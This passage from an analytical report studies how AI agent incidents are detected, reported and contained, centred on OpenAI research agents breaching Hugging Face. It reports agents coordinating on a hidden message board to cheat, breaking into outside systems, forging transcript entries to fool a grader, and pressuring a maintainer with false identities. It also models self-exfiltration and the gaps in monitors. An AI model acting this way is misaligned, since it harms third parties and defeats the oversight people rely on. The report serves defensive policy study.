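These intervals also depend on the start date used. Fortune dates the hack from 9 July, the day Hugging Face's reconstruction begins. OpenAI uses 8 July for the start of the incident and 11 July for the start of the damage to Hugging Face. OpenAI recognised what its agents had done 12 days after 8 July, which was 73 days after the failed attempt to get online on 8 May.

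### Why the agents' cooperation went unnoticed

OpenAI already had software that could have caught the agents early. Its reasoning monitors read the text in which a model works through a problem and look for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI had used them mainly on agents that write code for its own staff, not on research runs. The agents' reasoning in the hacking tests concealed very little. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the board, and others reasoned openly about cheating.

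OpenAI has since extended these monitors to research runs. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the actual alert. If staff had acted on that earlier alert, they might have prevented the breach. But OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and verifying it was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI also does not say how often the monitors would have raised false alarms on its many harmless runs.

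The message board was easy to notice. When OpenAI copied the relevant part of the server on 20 July, it contained about 20 million files and folders, which had accumulated in the two weeks since the server was rebuilt. About 1.2 million belonged to the board, and most of the rest also seemed to come from agents trying to cheat. A count of new folders would probably have shown that something was wrong, as the server overload had on 4 July, but nobody seems to have been responsible for counting them.

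People saw parts of the problem on three occasions before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time they could explain what they saw more narrowly, such as by normal test behaviour or a software flaw. The security staff were looking for intruders, while the researchers who train models knew that agents find odd ways to cheat. To recognise an emergency, somebody had to combine the two and see that the cheating had become an intrusion. OpenAI now says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

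In *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Constellation Research observes that a kill switch is useful only to people who can see that they need it. OpenAI could have ended its agents' runs at any time between 8 and 19 July. It had the authority, the tools and, after 27 June, a fairly good description of the behaviour, but it had not judged this to be an incident. Most of the delay was therefore recognition time, even though detection had been quick more than once.

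### How far the records can be trusted

Investigators could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning and commands, and Hugging Face had its own logs. While removing the intruder, Hugging Face was also lucky enough to recover some of the agent's logs from the test server at Modal, and it built much of its timeline from them.

Even so, there was almost too much material for people to read. Wijk and colleagues worked from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. AI agents did most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. The investigators found several errors in the agents' analysis, and could not rule out that they had missed others or that the model had misled them on purpose.

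Agents had also put false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, recording commands other than the ones they had run. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the automated marker, which they wrongly believed would check their transcripts for cheating, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive people. Still, plans that rely on an agent's own log call for caution, because the people who most need to trust the log will be reading it after something has gone wrong.

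It is harder to check what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, than what the agents did. The investigators' remit covered only 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. OpenAI itself supplied the dates for the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the alert of 19 July. These dates do not flatter the company, which makes them more credible.

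Some public dates have also changed. Hugging Face later corrected the length of the campaign in its timeline, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 30 July it also corrected its account of the outside parties involved. The two figures in circulation for the campaign's length cover different periods. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents were active outside OpenAI for about four and a half days and inside Hugging Face for about two and a half.

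### Other incidents

Much less is public about the other incidents of 2026. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past the controls on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Nobody found that it had reached patient records. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, groups this case with others in which agents entered real systems during training or evaluation. In one, agents reached a research organisation's private data, and in another they altered somebody else's database.

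The packages on RubyGems and the posts on the German wiki were public from the start, but nobody is known to have connected them with OpenAI until researchers went looking.

Anthropic searched its transcripts only after it knew it had a problem. Such a search can establish how far an incident reached, but it doesn't shorten the delay before anyone starts looking.

In several recent cases it is less clear whether an AI system was acting on its own initiative. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency is examining a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly accessed personal data. On 30 October, the cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis announced that an outsider had used AI agents to get into its internal systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security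 Incident* reports that the intruder saw customers' names and email addresses. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an agent that had tried to obtain cloud login details from the AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks succeeded at two other companies.

The Chainalysis attack was a crime with a person behind it, not a case of an AI system escaping control, but it still matters for detection. When autonomous agents were rare in other people's systems, an agent's style of working was a clue that something unusual had happened. Now that criminals use agents too, a security team that finds one has good reason to assume a criminal sent it. In July, Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker was a criminal's tool or a company's runaway test, and the evidence in its own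 systems looked much the same either way.

### Slow to notice and slow to tell

A long gap between an incident and its disclosure can mean that nobody noticed the incident, or that somebody noticed and did not report it. The distinction matters because the first problem calls for better monitoring and the second for better reporting.

In the attack on Hugging Face, almost all the delay was in noticing and recognising the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the day after. Hugging Face published a notice three days after it had locked the agents out. The details came more slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) pointed out that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and an OpenAI executive said the investigation was still going on. Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI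 gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed report with the little OpenAI had released by then. OpenAI gave its fuller account at the Black Hat conference on 5 August.

The earlier events follow the opposite pattern. A team at OpenAI saw the message board around 26 May, and the public heard about it 71 days later. OpenAI recognised the takeover of its server on 5 July, and told the software's maker within a day and the public after a month. Companies often keep such things private while they repair a flaw, and they may see no need to report a problem confined to their own machines. But agents had also been using other people's Hugging Face accounts in May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but if Hugging Face had known in May that OpenAI's agents were using exposed accounts on its site, it could have looked for the same thing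 in July and would have known whom to call on 13 July.

The broadest count of these delays comes from Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that Manifold has collected 59 public incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

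That median mixes both kinds of delay because it runs from the start of an incident to its announcement. It also depends on which event counts as the start. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, 13 days after its agents reached the internet on 8 July but 74 days after the first failed attempt in May. The incident is among the fastest in such a list if counted from the July date, but slightly slower than the median if counted from the May attempt.

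The true figure is probably higher than 70 days. Manifold's count went up to 30 October, so it could include an incident that began on 1 September only if somebody disclosed it within 59 days. Recent incidents with longer delays are missing because they are not public yet. The count also omits incidents that nobody ever noticed and those that companies noticed but never announced. Nobody knows how many there are of either kind.

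### What the delays would mean for a system that had spread

By the usual measures, OpenAI's agents were easy to detect. The incident had partly spread, because the agents had reached servers and accounts that OpenAI knew nothing about, but OpenAI still hosted the models and could switch them off. The containment window was therefore still open on 19 July. If the agents had taken a working copy of the model with them, it might have closed 11 days earlier. Late recognition left Hugging Face with compromised secrets and a disrupted weekend, but nobody lost control of the model.

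Suppose instead that one working copy had started on an outside server on 8 July and that nobody had understood this until 20 July. By then there would have been about three copies if the number doubled every seven days, or about 4,100 if it doubled every day. If the copy had started on 26 May, when the first people at OpenAI saw something odd, even weekly doubling would have produced about 230 copies by the time the company recognised the problem.

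OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used that family of experimental models. Six days later, staff found another version still running with little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI was searching its own computers, with full authority and a list of what it owned, neither of which people would have when looking for copies on strangers' machines.

The attack also allows a very rough check on how easily people notice an uncontrolled agent. About 530 agents were active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, many of them for less than a day, and Hugging Face noticed them within two days and ten hours. That is one detection in 500 to 1,300 days of agent activity, or a chance of roughly 0.1% to 0.2% per agent per day, compared with 0.1% at the middle of the range used earlier for a spreading system. A single event can't establish such a rate, and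 the agents were not independent, since they were all attacking the same company. The rate for a quiet copy on a home computer is presumably lower, because these agents were making thousands of noisy attempts against a firm with AI-assisted security.

The test conditions also complicate the comparison. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had given some agents far more time to think than customers get. In a later experiment, it found that models tried to break into surrounding systems over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software of its public chatbot. Agents in ordinary use should therefore cause fewer incidents of this kind. But while these conditions made the agents more dangerous, they did not make them harder to detect. The research systems had weaker monitoring than OpenAI's products but still kept a nearly complete record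 of what the agents wrote and did. Nobody used that record until after an attack on another company and a second alert.

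## How a detected incident becomes an official warning

The person who first recognises an AI emergency can rarely order the more drastic measures against it. An engineer can pause a test, but only a government can tell every cloud company in a country to search its machines. The engineer first has to convince the company's leaders, and someone at the company has to tell an authority. Officials then have to work out who or what is responsible, choose a response and inform other countries whose networks are at risk. Each step uses up part of the containment window or, if the window has already closed, gives the system more time to grow.

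### Inside the company

Most people in this chain have a legitimate reason to wait. An engineer on call may not know whose problem it is, and a manager may want a fuller explanation before waking an executive. Lawyers may want to check anything that goes to a regulator. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege over the findings. That is ordinary legal advice, but it adds another person who may have to agree before the company releases the findings.

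At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board several weeks after a team saw it. Clear rules about who calls whom might have helped. Somani and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating risks. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

California law lets some employees bypass a manager who does nothing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, protects certain employees of companies that train the largest models when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that a "catastrophic risk"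 poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who has only seen a strange log file will seldom have enough evidence to meet this standard.

### When a company must tell an authority

California and New York both set reporting deadlines for "frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable models. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules for the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds fixed deadlines for companies that sign it.

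| Rules | Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours |
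| Both states, if death or serious injury is imminent | The police or another suitable authority | The developer discovers the imminent risk | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | The European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident; the Act sets no fixed period | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | The same EU bodies | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

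All the fixed deadlines start from knowledge of the incident, so they exclude the detection delay. A company that notices odd traffic and takes three weeks to understand it has not missed a deadline under California's law. New York's wording is stricter because the clock can start before the company reaches a formal conclusion, so a developer can't postpone its report just by delaying that conclusion.

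Such deadlines may matter little when a company is slow to recognise an incident, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI told the public a day after recognising its own part in the attack, well within either state's deadline. Nearly all the delay came earlier, before any of these deadlines would have started to run.

Even a report that reaches a state office on time may not reach the federal government. California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services "may" forward reports, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office has similar discretion. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) places that office under the superintendent of financial services, whose department also regulates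 banks and insurers. Neither law sets a deadline for forwarding reports, so an urgent one could wait at a state office before the federal government learns of it.

### Incidents that fall outside the rules

A system could spread without causing a reportable incident. California's law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
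- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Suppose a model copies itself to a stranger's server and runs there quietly without harming anyone. The first three categories don't apply. The developer would have to report the copy only if the model had deceived the developer while copying itself out, and the deception was serious enough for the fourth category. The 24-hour rule wouldn't require a report either, since it covers only critical safety incidents that also pose an imminent danger. The law is meant to give early notice, but it doesn't cover most of the period when notice would be most useful.

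New York has moved closer to California on definitions. Both laws define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the 72-hour deadline among the marked differences that remain.

The EU's code of practice deals with escape more directly, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights, whether or not anybody is injured. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. But companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. The EU's AI Act still binds them, though its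 definition of a serious incident depends on harm, much as California's does.

SB 53's size limit excludes other cases, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Researchers usually estimate training at about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need some 600 trillion tokens to reach the limit, far more than developers have reported using. The Qwen model of that size, which produced working copies in a third of its replication tests, is almost certainly below the limit. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

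SB 53 also places no reporting duty on the people most likely to find a copy of a lost model, such as a cloud provider, a victim or the owner of an infected computer. They can report voluntarily through the confidential portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of Cal OES, California's emergency office. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. A small hosting company with good evidence could have a harder time getting attention than the developer that lost the model.

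### Growth while the clock runs

The earlier growth formula implies that if a system has already spread, a delay of T days multiplies its number of copies by 2^(T/d), where d is the doubling time in days. The table gives this factor for several of the deadlines, ignoring hardware limits.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.1 times as many | 2 times |
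| 72 hours | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 days | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| 15 days | 4.4 times | About 33,000 times |

If the number of copies doubles every week, a 15-day wait would hurt the response but not ruin it. In the earlier model of a growing system, with a 0.1% daily chance of noticing each copy, there were about 70 copies at the median time of first detection. There would be about 94 after 72 hours and about 310 after 15 days. The longer wait would leave investigators with more than three times as many machines to find, but the task would be similar in kind.

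A 15-day deadline is useless if the number of copies doubles every day. In that time, even a single copy would spread to about 7,700 of 10,000 suitable machines, according to the growth formula with a hardware ceiling.

These figures are the worst case under the deadlines. A company can report on the first day, and it can start shutting down its own machines before it reports to anyone. The delay matters mainly for measures that need someone else's authority or help. Both states let a developer amend its first report later, which should ease any concern among companies that three days is too short to establish what happened. The first report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that has reached a reasonable belief that an incident occurred should be able to write this in an afternoon.

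### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts without instructions. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to an executive order directing federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

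The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may set the limits of the task or protect human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. According to National Law Review, if an outsider tricks an agent with hidden text on a web page, the agencies treat what the agent does next as instructed. The guidance also includes a category for near misses, which are events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

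Neither definition requires an injury, so the guidance covers the quiet copy that California's law leaves out. The agencies ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. They also ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

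But all of this is voluntary. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in court. That would help after an incident, but a company that detects one can still legally choose not to call the NSA.

The guidance has also been criticised for mainly addressing organisations that train or test highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party, and none of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the definition leaves out agents that obey an attacker's hidden instructions.

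His own article partly answers the first criticism, since it acknowledges that under Practice 8.1 AI companies should notify the organisations they affect. The guidance lacks advice for those organisations, which may notice an intruding agent days before its developer does. They also depend on the developer to notify them quickly. Many companies keep security logs for only 90 days, according to the article, and Google took about four months to confirm one breach by its agents. After a delay that long, the victim may have deleted the evidence of what else the agent did.

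The British government has already had a case that fits the American definition. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity task. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm and published its account on 4 August. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary products. Because there was no injury, California would probably not have required the case to be reported as a loss of control, but another laboratory would want to know about it before running a similar test.

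Experts at a NIST workshop in May identified other problems that could delay a report. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists the need for stronger contract terms on who must notify whom, and the difficulty of reproducing an incident when a model gives different outputs under similar conditions. Because of that difficulty, an official who asks a company to demonstrate the problem may see the agent behave normally.

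### Establishing who or what is responsible

Attribution involves finding out which model acted, who was running it and whether anyone told it to do what it did. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, because anyone can run a model with published weights, and a thief may be using a company's account.

The last of these questions is the hardest, and the American definition of a control incident depends on it. Evidence that nobody instructed an agent is usually in its prompts and reasoning, which the victim doesn't have. Some cases have a mixed answer. A criminal might release an agent that keeps going after the police arrest him, or a state might steal a model and then lose control of it. In both cases, a person would have started the incident but an AI system would now be running it, and officials would need to know the second fact more urgently.

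### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of exercises at RAND that showed how much attribution matters to a government. RAND ran the same scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times with different participants over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

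The groups had 11 to 14 members each, 50 people in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven who had served at the level of the roles they played. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials filled every place in the fourth group but only one of twelve in the third.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the US, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The participants have to advise the president before anyone knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

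The participants wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent that nobody controlled, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading, which the US could hardly do while mobilising against China.

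A wrong attribution could therefore do more damage than a late one. Mobilising against China over an attack by an uncontrolled agent would draw attention away from the agent and antagonise a country whose help the US needed. But the participants felt pressure to act quickly. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures, and they worried that hostile states would exploit the confusion.

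Some measures seemed right to the participants whoever was responsible. These "no-regret" responses were to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, to isolate data centres that might be compromised, and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Starting with these measures would let officials act in the first hours without first establishing who was responsible. Strengthening defences is useful in any case, but isolating the wrong data centre could cause a hospital to lose its records, so "no-regret" somewhat overstates how safe the measures are. The participants asked for better estimates of the economic and social effects of emergency measures.

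Participants also doubted that the government could do much of what they wanted it to do. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. Participants asked for a way to analyse AI models quickly, and many noted that this might require help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would use to organise the response.

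### What the exercise cannot prove

The exercise is good evidence that experienced people find attribution decisive when they face this kind of crisis. It doesn't show how long attribution would take, because the scenario's designers supplied the answer after a week. In that week, the number of agents would have doubled at a seven-day doubling time, or grown 128-fold at a one-day doubling time. Real investigators might need a day or several months, and might never be sure.

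The exercise also cannot show how likely such an attack is, or whether the capabilities the participants asked for would work. RAND chose people for their experience and interest in the subject, and made small changes to the scenario between runs. Officials who had to command real forces and deal with lawyers and the public might behave differently from people in a two-hour meeting. Smith and colleagues present their results as an initial view. They plan further runs in which participants may be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would usefully test whether faster attribution leads to better decisions.

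The scenario also begins very late. By the first turn, 26 people are dead, so nobody has to argue that there is an emergency. The participants never face the harder decision of whether to disrupt a company or a city because of a few strange log entries.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Officials would have little guidance for that decision. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to such an incident or which warning signs were best.

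Fixed triggers would save time because people would already have agreed when to act. They would also protect whoever raises the alarm from ridicule or blame, and investigators could later check whether people followed the rule. When OpenAI's security staff saw agents misusing an internal server on 27 June, they advised that the hacking test could continue. A rule that any agent with unauthorised administrator access must stop would have left less room for interpretation. The October guidance recommends a small-scale trigger of this kind, in which companies automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents.

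The case against acting on weak evidence rests on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a measure costs C, would prevent a loss of L if the incident is real, and the probability that it is real is p. On average the measure is worth taking if

**p > C / L**

Suppose a real incident would cause $100 million of damage. Suspending one customer's account, at a cost of $10,000, is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.01% chance that the alarm is real. Shutting down a data centre, at a cost of $10 million, is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%. In the earlier monitoring example, one alarm in 10,000 was real, which is just about enough to justify suspending the account. After a second independent check, 9% of the alarms were real, which is slightly too few to justify shutting down the data centre.

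The obvious weakness of this calculation is that it seems to justify almost any response, on almost no evidence, when L is as large as the end of civilisation. But the response can cause a catastrophe too, as a military mobilisation against the wrong country might, and then C is also enormous. Officials would also be guessing at both numbers, because nobody has yet seen this kind of incident.

Triggers can fail in other ways. People tend to treat whatever falls below a threshold as safe, and a threshold based on injury would let a system spread for weeks without alarming anyone. An attacker who knew the rule could set it off to make a company shut itself down.

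These objections are much stronger against triggers for drastic measures than against a rule that someone must make a phone call. A sensible arrangement would set triggers in advance for easy, reversible steps, such as pausing a run, saving the logs and notifying an authority within hours, and leave mobilisations and national shutdowns to people's judgement. Even then, someone needs to decide beforehand who has the authority to make those judgements and who takes over if that person is unavailable.

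### Telling other countries

Participants in all four of RAND's exercises said the US would need international cooperation, including from China, against an uncontrolled AI agent, but thought it would be hard to arrange within the scenario's few days. They therefore wanted a back channel with China set up beforehand, through which officials could become familiar with the danger and later coordinate a response.

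The two governments have since announced something similar. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement a day later used a different name for the talks, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two sides will need to agree on what counts as an incident and who on each side receives the call when one occurs.

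A warning between rivals is also difficult because the government that sends it has to reveal a weakness. If an American company lost control of a model, telling China might expose what the model could do and which systems it had entered. Chinese officials might suspect that the warning was cover for a deliberate attack. They would want evidence, and the best evidence might be logs that the company regards as trade secrets and the NSA regards as intelligence. The two governments would save days by agreeing in advance on which records to share.

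Even friendly countries lack a common way to describe these events. Eurasia Review's article notes that one company may report as a safety anomaly what another would call a cyber incident and a third a research artefact. It proposes a short standard record of the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how people detected and contained it, and whom it affected. The record would also separate what investigators observed from what they think the agent intended. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. A standard record would help with both, because officials in another country could start searching their own networks without first working out what the sender meant.

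## What authorities can still do after a system has spread

Once officials have accepted a warning and decided whom to tell, they must choose a measure that will stop the system. If it has already spread, the remaining measures require more people to agree, cause more disruption and leave more doubt about whether the system is gone.

### From ending a run to shutting down a country

| Measure | Who can order it | What they need to know | Main cost | Effect after spread |
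|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a run | The developer | Which run is responsible | Lost work | None on copies elsewhere |
| Isolate a data centre | Its owner or a government | Which building the system is in | An outage for other customers | Stops only the copies inside |
| Close accounts at several providers | Each provider separately | Which accounts the agents use | Some innocent customers lose access | Stops agents that call hosted models |
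| Divide networks | Network operators and governments | Roughly where the copies are | Disrupted trade and public services | Slows further spread but removes nothing |
| Shut down infrastructure nationally or globally | Heads of government | That the system is more dangerous than the shutdown | Possibly many deaths | Uncertain |

Companies are trying to make the first measure faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff must now pause an agent after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In July, they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In August, a US congressman's office called for a "kill switch" in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But Axios points out that no single switch can turn off a powerful AI system,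 because such systems run across many computers.

Isolating a data centre works if the whole system is inside it. Gruetzemacher thinks few incidents would involve only two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one is probably already widely distributed. If he is right, authorities may have to go straight from a local outage to restrictions on national infrastructure.

Closing accounts is the most useful measure against agents that depend on a hosted model. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the login details an agent needs. But an agent with stolen keys from four companies can keep working until all four have blocked them, and it may use the last working key to obtain more.

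Dividing a network stops copies of the AI system in one part from reaching machines in another. Copies that have their own hardware keep running, so investigators still have to search every part. Officials would also want stronger evidence before cutting off a region than before closing an account, but as the system spreads, more people each hold a piece of that evidence.

A late search is also less likely to find every copy. If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance that they find all N copies is 0.99^N. The last three rows of the table use the earlier model's copy counts at the median time of first detection, assuming weekly doubling and progressively worse sensors.

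| Copies when the search begins | Chance of finding them all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 70 | 49% | 0.7 |
| 690 | 0.1% | 7 |

If seven copies remained and their number still doubled every week, there would be 690 again after about 46 days. The searchers in the last row are as good as those in the first but started about two months later.

### Circuit-breakers and graduated measures

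Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. For accidental cases, which arise from the way systems interact, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers set up in advance. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. Breaking the connections between AI systems should end this kind of incident, so operators can investigate and reset.

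An adversarial system may adapt to whatever people do, so he proposes measures that become more severe in steps. More senior officials authorise each step, and it stays in force until checks confirm that the threat has gone. He sorts the measures into three classes:

- Class 0 measures affect no more than one facility. They include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.
- Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, dividing networks or disabling robots.
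- Class 2 measures shut down power and production on a wide scale. Gruetzemacher expects them to affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and reserves them for the imminent loss of human power over the world.

Choosing between the two kinds of response depends on attribution, which investigators may not have in the first hours. A sensible compromise would be to let circuit-breakers trip in either case, since people can reset them, and to escalate if the system returns. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents will combine both types. He also wants a failed circuit-breaker to leave systems disconnected, so that damaging it doesn't keep them running.

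Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still function when detection works badly, but this is hard to accept for most of his measures. A circuit-breaker shortens the response time, but it must still react to some measurement. A trading halt reacts to prices, whereas a copy running quietly on a home computer changes no comparable figure. The Class 1 measures assume that authorities can reach the infrastructure the system uses, and he warns that a sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices. Class 2 measures could work without anyone knowing where the copies are, but he says that deciding to use them requires extremely confident verification, which officials are unlikely to get quickly.

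In his framework, early warning would be most useful during the "self-exfiltration window", when a highly capable system has escaped but hasn't yet built up spare copies and still depends on machines that investigators can identify. If investigators miss that window, they may face a "rogue AI" that is deeply embedded in infrastructure and prepared for their countermeasures. A less capable system might become a "swarm" of copies that are individually unimpressive but too numerous to remove easily.

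Gruetzemacher thinks people have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. Otherwise, any surviving copies will start again in roughly the same conditions as before. He suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" that allows diagnosis before normal work resumes. He also says recovery can begin once the system is contained, but will be harder while it survives.

### Three global options

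Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the US could do alone and at short notice in the worst case. He assumes that the system has spread around the world, or soon will, and that officials have already judged it an imminent catastrophic threat. The three options he considers are an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

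The first would involve detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Vermeer lists four things that would have to be true for this to work:

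- The pulse damages the right equipment. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody can find out in practice without causing a pulse.
- The US has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
- The AI system suffers more than people do. They would lose electricity, communications and the computers they might need for the rest of the fight, while the system might restore itself from backups.
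- Other nuclear powers don't retaliate, even though the operation would look exactly like a first strike.

He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. He says that if officials know which buildings matter, they would probably do better to cut the power to them. But officials would know which buildings matter only if somebody had traced the system.

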